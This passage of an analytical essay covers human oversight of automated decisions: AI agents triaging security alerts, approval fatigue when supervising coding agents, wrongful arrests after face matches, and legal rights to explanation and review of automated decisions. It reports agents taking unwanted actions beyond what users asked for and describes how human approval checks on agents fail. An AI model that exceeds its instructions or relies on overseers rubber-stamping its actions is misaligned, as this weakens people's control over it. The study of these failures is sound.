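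People may become worse at spotting attacks when attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group practised on simulated alarms of which 52% were real threats, and another on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. The group that had practised with more real threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Even the 12% set is far from the conditions that Yang and colleagues measured, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in practice.

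One remedy is to produce fewer useless alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules caused much more work when they did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or did not limit repeated alerts. Better-designed rules cut the workload at one security centre without reducing coverage.

Another approach is to let AI investigate each alert and close the harmless ones. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding records before they closed an alert or passed it to an analyst. They missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each of the five common methods they used.

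Many of these errors followed an empty search. With four of the five methods, agents dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, although an empty search shows only that one query found nothing. Marta's software made a similar mistake when it treated the lack of recorded planning experience as evidence that she had none. Asking the agents to check their own work introduced more errors than it fixed. With one method, they corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and with another, they corrected 25 but changed 132.

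Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. The first had to record a proposed decision, the second challenged it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third judged between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

The result is impressive, but 18% of the test alerts came from attacks. By the published figures, the system escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. In a centre where only ten of every 100,000 alerts are real, the same rate would send analysts about 1,200 harmless ones. That is far fewer than all 100,000, but analysts would still spend nearly all their time on false alarms. The attacks were also alike, with two detection rules producing 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share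 of the research on alert screening had tested systems in working security centres.

### Approval fatigue

An organisation could instead have an agent propose each action and an analyst approve it. The danger is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from people who use agents to write software, but an analyst who approves 200 proposed lockouts a day does similar work.

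Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Like a low override rate, that figure is weak evidence by itself. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

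An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how much safe work the classifier would have interrupted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

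People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unwanted actions. Others could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved more of the unwanted actions than the first group.

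Some prompts are also hard to judge because they show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. An analyst who sees "disable account 4471" has the same problem if the screen does not show that the account belongs to the doctor on night duty.

People may pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its single requests, though plans also give people more to disagree with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, so they may be shifting their attention rather than withdrawing it. However, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners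 described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent whose overseer approves everything as a formality is more autonomous than its settings indicate. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals, checking a sample of reviews for quality, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect.

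### Arrests after face matches

Face-matching software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. The score beside each face measures similarity, not the chance that the two pictures show the same person. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs would return about ten innocent people, even if the culprit was not in the database.

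Face recognition software matched Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, to a suspect with a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that a restaurant employee picked him out of a photo lineup. It also says police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular, or that a search of licence plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges.

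In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known cases of this kind in the United States. Nobody knows the true number, or how many searches police made, so the cases do not give an error rate. Face matching can also lead police to guilty people, and witnesses misidentify innocent people without any software. But the cases do show how the human checks failed.

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler, 2026) reports that police went from the face match to a photo lineup in at least seven cases. The software had already selected somebody who resembled the culprit, so that person stood out among the other photographs. In other cases, an officer compared the two pictures and found them alike. These checks were not independent of the software, because a lookalike good enough to produce a match can also fool a person. Police often skipped independent checks, such as finding out where the suspect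 was at the time of the crime.

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank's fraud investigator had sent the culprit's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told one police force that the name came from face recognition. The other two forces heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first force's investigation, which made one unverified match look like two pieces of evidence.

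Release does not undo the harm of such an arrest. A father whom Jacksonville police wrongly arrested lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order (Payne, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, 2026). A Louisiana sheriff's office paid Randal Reid $200,000 for the nearly one week he spent in jail (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent about six months in custody on accusations of bank fraud in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). The city of Fargo has asked the court to dismiss her case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026).

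Face-matching errors may affect some racial groups more than others. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), a British solicitor's account of the case, quotes police and crime commissioners on a test of the face-matching tool in the UK's national police database. They said that in some circumstances the tool was more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian people than white people.

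#### Reforms and the two-person rule

Many police forces tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. Florence, Kentucky, had this policy, according to the complaint of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud at a bank he had not visited. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not decided whether the detective is liable. In Reno, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger testified that a match needed corroboration and that he had none at the time, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

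When Detroit settled a wrongful arrest case, it barred its officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. This rule is stronger than a reminder that matches are only leads, because officers cannot request a warrant until they have other evidence. Indiana has put a similar protection into law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using face recognition.

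Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a wrong match could lead to someone's detention. It takes effect with the other rules for listed uses in December 2027.

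A second reviewer reduces errors only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes and their errors are unrelated, both accept 9%. If they mistake the same faces, the figure stays close to 30%. Police would do better to have one person compare the faces and another, who has not seen the pictures, check the suspect's whereabouts. Article 26 of the Act supports this approach by barring police who search recorded images from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

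### Exemptions for fraud prevention

Lawmakers often exempt fraud prevention from the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. The Colorado General Assembly excluded cybersecurity, controls against money laundering and "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from its Act. The GDPR has no such general exemption, so the Dutch authority could fine Uber.

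There are good reasons for some exemption. A bank has to stop a stolen card within seconds, and a duty to review each block first would give the thief time to keep spending. A full explanation could reveal how the bank detects fraud. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity. A slow review would also harm other customers, who may lose their savings.

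Colorado's wording goes beyond these reasons. It covers activities "relating to" a technology, whether they last a minute or end a customer relationship. The clause then lists identity checks, monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". The word "including" comes before that list, which suggests that the items are examples and that a bank's voluntary fraud score is exempt too. A consumer's lawyer could still argue from the word "required" that the clause protects only controls that a law requires.

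The exemption for complying with economic sanctions excludes face recognition unless its sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity, but the fraud exemption has no such limit. A shop or bank that compared customers' faces with pictures of suspected fraudsters could therefore try to rely on the fraud exemption.

The strongest argument against a blanket exemption is that fraud detection is especially prone to false positives. Most people are honest, so even accurate software may flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Michigan's fraud detector was far from accurate and did much worse. An accusation can also spread beyond the organisation that made it, as happened to Kimberlee Williams.

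Secrecy does not justify the exemption either, because under another clause of the Act nobody has to disclose information to the extent that doing so would break federal law or compromise a legally required fraud-prevention or security programme. The legislature could have extended that clause to voluntary programmes and exempted only short holds. A bank could then freeze a payment within a second and keep its detection methods secret, but an employee would have to examine the customer's records before the bank closed the account.

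## Notice, explanation and appeal for the person affected

A customer can challenge a wrong fraud block only if she finds out about it and learns enough to dispute it. The same is true of job applicants, patients and tenants. "User agency" usually means control over a product that someone has chosen to use. People whom a system acts upon did not choose it, and for them agency consists of five powers:

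1. knowing that the system acted
2. understanding why
3. correcting the facts it used
4. refusing automation, so that a person decides
5. getting the result changed

### One refused tenancy

Leila, an invented applicant, wants to rent a flat. The landlord's screening software gives her 38 points out of 100, below the pass mark of 60. It took off 17 points because a data broker had linked her to an eviction case involving another woman called Leila. It took off further points because she arrived from abroad last year and has no local credit history.

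If the landlord emails Leila to say only that the flat has gone to somebody else, she has no reason to ask for an explanation. She will probably apply to another landlord, who may buy data from the same broker.

If an email about the decision mentions an automated score but gives no reasons, the person affected doesn't know which fact to correct. She might send payslips to prove an income that the software never counted against her.

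If she learns of the eviction case but cannot get it removed, refusing an automated decision will not help much, because an employee would read the same record and probably turn her down too.

If she gets the record removed but cannot have a person review her case, her appeal only means that the software scores her again. Her new score is 55, so she still fails. A human reviewer could accept a reference from her landlord abroad, which the form has no field for.

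Even a sympathetic employee cannot help a rejected rental applicant if the employee lacks the authority to reverse the refusal or if another tenant has already signed the lease.

The powers do not always depend on each other this strictly. Someone whose record is accurate has nothing to correct but may still deserve a different result. A landlord who reviews refusals without being asked can also help applicants who never knew about the software.

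### The five powers in four laws

The table assumes that the software played a large enough part in the decision to trigger each law.

| Power | GDPR | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Notice about automated decisions when the organisation collects the data | Information about the decision | Notice before use | Public notice before use; individual disclosure after an adverse outcome |
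| Understanding | Explanation on request | Explanation on request | Access to the output and how the business used it | Role of the software; more detail on request |
| Correcting | Yes | Yes | Under general privacy law | Facts, but not scores or opinions |
| Refusing automation | Human intervention | Human intervention | Opt-out, unless the business offers an appeal or is exempt | No |
| Changing the result | Right to contest | Right to contest | Human appeal, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | Human review, if "commercially reasonable" |

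#### The EU and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

If an organisation automates a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention reasons for the decision, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

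The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that argument in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

The judges based their answer on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be acceptable. The judges linked this right to Article 22(3), since people cannot effectively contest a decision they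 do not understand.

A good explanation for Leila would be that without the eviction case she would have scored 55, still below the pass mark of 60. She would then learn about the wrong record and know that correcting it would not be enough. But a landlord could just as truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a higher income, and she would then look for a better job instead of disputing the record. The explanation should therefore cover the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, rather than just any change that would have produced a pass.

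The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to respond to such requests, which they can extend by two months if necessary.

#### Article 22C in the UK

The UK's Article 22C requires organisations that make significant decisions solely by automated means to tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike Article 22(3) of the GDPR, it lists information about the decision as a safeguard. This helps with the first power, but an organisation could tell Leila that software had refused her without telling her about the eviction case. She would have to use her separate right of access to find that out. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, like SCHUFA, does not bind UK courts.

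#### California's choice between opt-out and appeal

The National Law Review notes that California's regulations cover even simple rule-based credit scoring if nobody really reviews an important lending decision. The business must tell people before it uses such a system. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this notice must describe the right to opt out and how the business would decide without the software. Afterwards, people can ask what the specific output was and how the business used it.

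The business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The business chooses which to offer, so Leila may get only the option that suits her landlord. If she could opt out, a person would handle her application before any refusal, but she could fall behind applicants whom the software approves within minutes. An appeal avoids that initial delay, but a person reviews her application only after the software has refused it.

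Businesses don't have to offer either option for some hiring and admissions software. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is exempt if it uses the software solely to assess how well someone would perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. If its software met that standard, Marta's retailer could reject her without offering either option. The exception makes some sense under the error argument, because software that works well leaves fewer mistakes to correct. But software can work well on average and still misread every hospital job, and applicants who cannot appeal are less likely to alert the employer to that fault. Under the entitlement argument, the software's average performance would not justify denying Marta a hearing.

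### Colorado's review procedure

Colorado has no opt-out, but its rules for what follows an adverse outcome are more detailed. The Colorado General Assembly requires a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. On request, the person can get instructions for correcting factual errors and an opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Staney gives the deadlines in the rules adopted in November 2026. The first disclosure is due within 30 days of the decision, and further information within 15 days of a request. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days.

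If the landlord uses all the time allowed and Leila replies immediately at each step, she receives the disclosure on day 30 and the further information on day 45. She then asks for a review and gets the result on day 90. Even if she skips the request for information, she waits 75 days. That may give her time to correct her record before she applies elsewhere, but it is probably too late to get this flat.

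#### What the landlord has to explain

The value of the disclosure depends on how specific it is. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the applicant is told that the record showed four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve, they can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the employer's conclusion.

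Under the August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law, a company had to give the principal reasons for a decision and could not simply refer to its internal standards. If a score was a principal reason, the company had to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how the software had influenced the decision would have broken the rules.

Under the statute, people can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Leila can have the eviction case removed, but she cannot demand a score of 70. The August draft partly addressed this limit by requiring the company to repeat the decision with the corrected data, which would raise Leila's score to 55. She would still need the human review to argue that her missing credit history should not count against her.

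#### Who reviews the case

The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful human review as review by someone with training, authority to change the decision, and enough information about the software's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law added a requirement that reviewers be independent. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Managers could not steer the result or retaliate. The company also had to record what evidence the reviewer had, when the review took place and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the decision.

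In October, Crenshaw objected that the rules on human review were still more prescriptive than the statute, which does not mention independence. Staney confirms the deadlines in the adopted text but not whether the independence requirement survived, so a landlord cannot safely rely on the August wording. The case for independence is strong either way, because a reviewer who made the first decision can reverse it only by admitting a mistake. A landlord with one employee may have nobody else to ask, which is a good reason for the words "whenever feasible".

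Under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review, so a company cannot have a second program confirm the first one's answer while an employee signs it. This does not make the reviewer's judgement independent of the software, because the reviewer may already have seen the original score. In August, the ban covered "ADMT", the statutory term for automated decision-making technology, which excludes some tools used only to translate or summarise. A reviewer could perhaps have used one of these tools to translate Leila's foreign reference, but also to get a summary that left out the most important sentence.

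In one of the Colorado department's August examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, then confirms the refusal without examining any other evidence. Checking the software alone would not count as review under Utah's draft definition for healthcare. The Colorado example also assumes that the credit score was right, which a customer with Leila's problem would dispute first.

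#### The "commercially reasonable" limit

A company does not have to offer a review that would be commercially unreasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed factors for deciding this, including the severity and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, the cost, the company's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft required the company to prove with specific evidence that a review would be commercially unreasonable.

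The draft presumed that review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. In its example, a property company refuses to renew a low-income tenant's lease because of alleged violations, but the software's data leaves out investigations that cleared the tenant. The company would have to review the evidence unless it could prove that doing so was impossible or could not change the outcome. Leila's position is less clear, because she has lost the chance of one flat rather than her existing home.

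Including the availability of reviewers as a factor is risky, because a company that dismissed its letting staff when it bought the software could argue that it had nobody qualified to review refusals. A regulator could prevent this by asking whether the company could have kept or hired a reviewer at reasonable cost, instead of whether it has one now.

### How many people appeal

A right to review on request protects only people who use it, and few do. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed. KFF also found that people with plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims for payment, and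 insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Users can complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints by software alone, and can then go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in roughly the first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Platforms reported billions of moderation decisions over the same period. Complaining to a platform takes a few clicks, so a lack of time or money cannot fully explain why most people don't do it. Many may not care about one deleted comment, or may accept that the platform was right.

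#### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 81.7% reversal rate covers only the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed. Those reversals made up 9.6% of all denials, and nobody appealed another 88.3%. The share of all denials that should have been reversed could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the unappealed denials deserved reversal, to about 98%, if all of them did.

People who appeal differ from those who do not. They may have more persistent doctors or stronger cases, a possibility that UnitedHealth's critics have to account for. Some people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. A reversal also does not prove the first decision was a mistake, because the appeal may include a test result the insurer had not received.

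A random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those people chose to appeal. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 denials of advance approval, drawn from one week in 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. About 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure cannot simply replace the 81.7%, because it comes from an earlier year and uses a stricter definition of error, but it shows how different the two measures can be.

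Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals. A patient does not appeal when an insurer approves a useless treatment.

#### Review by default or on request

Suppose that two landlords each refuse 1,000 applicants. In both cases, 100 applicants appeal and 80 of them win, all correctly.

| | Landlord A | Landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed on appeal | 80 | 80 |
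| Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | 20 | 500 |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 10% | 58% |

The landlords' appeal statistics are identical. At £6 per review, each landlord pays £600 for reviews on request and would pay £6,000 to have a person review every refusal. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the extra £5,400 would overturn only 20 more wrong refusals at landlord A, at £270 each, compared with 500 at landlord B, at less than £11 each. To choose between the two systems, a landlord needs to check a random sample of unappealed refusals and estimate how many were wrong.

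Review on request differs from review by default in more than cost. It leaves the choice to the applicant, but it favours those who understand the letter, speak the language and have time to reply. Review by default reaches everyone, but the reviewer may lack evidence that only the applicant could supply. An employee who reread Leila's file without hearing from her would see the eviction case and no sign that it belonged to somebody else.

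For severe decisions that are hard to reverse, it is best to have a person review a refusal before it goes out and then let the applicant respond to the reasons for it. For decisions with little at stake, review on request is enough if the organisation also checks a sample of the cases that nobody appeals.

### Objections to explanation and review

#### Cost

AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, told Colorado that a review function needs qualified staff, training, access to primary evidence and a system for tracking and documenting cases. It warned that businesses might have two months or less to build this once the requirements were settled. Crenshaw added that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

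The complaint about timing is fair, since a rushed company may train its reviewers badly, but it justifies a later deadline rather than no review. Part of the cost also depends on how often the company makes mistakes. If its software makes few and gives clear reasons, the company should get fewer appeals and can resolve the easy ones quickly. Small organisations are in a harder position because they pay for training and record-keeping even if nobody appeals.

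#### Gaming

The October draft treated a final score as personal data that a company must hand over on request. Crenshaw argued that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model, which would help fraudsters and competitors. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the score.

The risk is real for simple models. If a score is a fixed number of points plus a weighted sum of five traits, the formula has six unknowns, so six applicants with sufficiently different traits could pool their exact scores and calculate all six. Reconstructing a complex model would take far more applicants, and the result would only be approximate.

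The harm this does depends on what people can do with the knowledge. An applicant who learns that unpaid rent lowers the score has a reason to pay on time. One who learns that a certain phrase in a cover letter raises it can add the phrase without becoming a better tenant. A company can reduce this kind of gaming by checking facts against documents and no longer giving points for things that are easy to fake. Leila would need to know more than the categories of data used, because she could not learn from "rental history" that the broker had confused her with somebody else.

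The sources of the data matter for the same reason. The October draft required companies to name them and presumed that companies knew where their vendors had obtained the data. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and suggested, as a fallback, that companies identify only the source that supplied them directly. Leila could still find the broker that way and ask it where the eviction case came from. Without the broker's name, she could correct the record with one landlord and still have the same error appear when she applied to the next.

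#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets. The EU's judges held that a company cannot simply refuse on that ground. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

Colorado leaves more to the company. The Colorado General Assembly's statute doesn't require anyone to disclose a trade secret, but a company that withholds information must tell the person so. Leila would then know that something was missing, but no independent body would have checked whether it was really a secret. In August, the Colorado Department of Law partly addressed this for software developers by requiring them to cite a legal basis for withholding information from their customers and to meet the disclosure duty in another way.

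In most cases, the conflict between explaining a decision and keeping the software's workings secret is smaller than companies suggest. A landlord can tell Leila that an eviction case lowered her score by 17 points without revealing how the software weighs anything else. Secrecy is a bigger problem if she accepts the facts but argues that the formula is unfair. An authority or court that can examine the model in confidence would then help her much more than a promise from the landlord.

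### Suspending the decision during review

A successful review may come too late if the decision takes effect first. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed that companies suspend an adverse outcome "where possible" while they corrected data or reviewed the decision. In an October comment, which Contestability describes, Thornhill also asked for protection against avoidable harm during that time. The GDPR is weaker on this point. Article 18 lets people restrict the use of disputed data while the organisation checks it, but the restriction does not by itself reverse a decision already made.

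Suspending a decision during the review works best when the decision would take away something the person already has. As with a reversible hold, suspension is better when the chance that the decision is wrong is above K/(H + K), where H is the harm of enforcing a wrong decision during the review and K is the harm of delaying a right one.

Suppose a landlord's software proposes not to renew a lease. If the decision is wrong, the tenant loses her home and suffers $20,000 of harm. If it is correct, suspending it for 45 days costs the landlord $2,700 in unpaid rent. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the decision is wrong is more than about 12%.

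If reviewers correctly reverse most contested decisions, there is a strong case for suspending decisions while they are under review. The reversal rate is a bad guide to decisions overall, but it is useful here because suspension applies only to cases under review. But automatic suspension would encourage some people to appeal only to gain time, which would lower the reversal rate. A company can limit this by reviewing quickly, which also helps people with good cases.

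US constitutional law makes a similar distinction for public benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because claimants might have nothing to live on while they waited for a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

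A refusal of something new is harder to suspend. Leila has no tenancy to continue, so the landlord would have to keep the flat empty. At $1,800 a month, holding it for 45 days would cost $2,700 in lost rent and keep another tenant waiting, whether or not the refusal was wrong. If one contested refusal in five is wrong, holding the flat is worthwhile only when it would spare a wrongly refused applicant more than $13,500 of harm. A landlord could instead tell applicants about the eviction record before refusing them and allow two days for a reply, or offer Leila the next similar flat if she wins her review.
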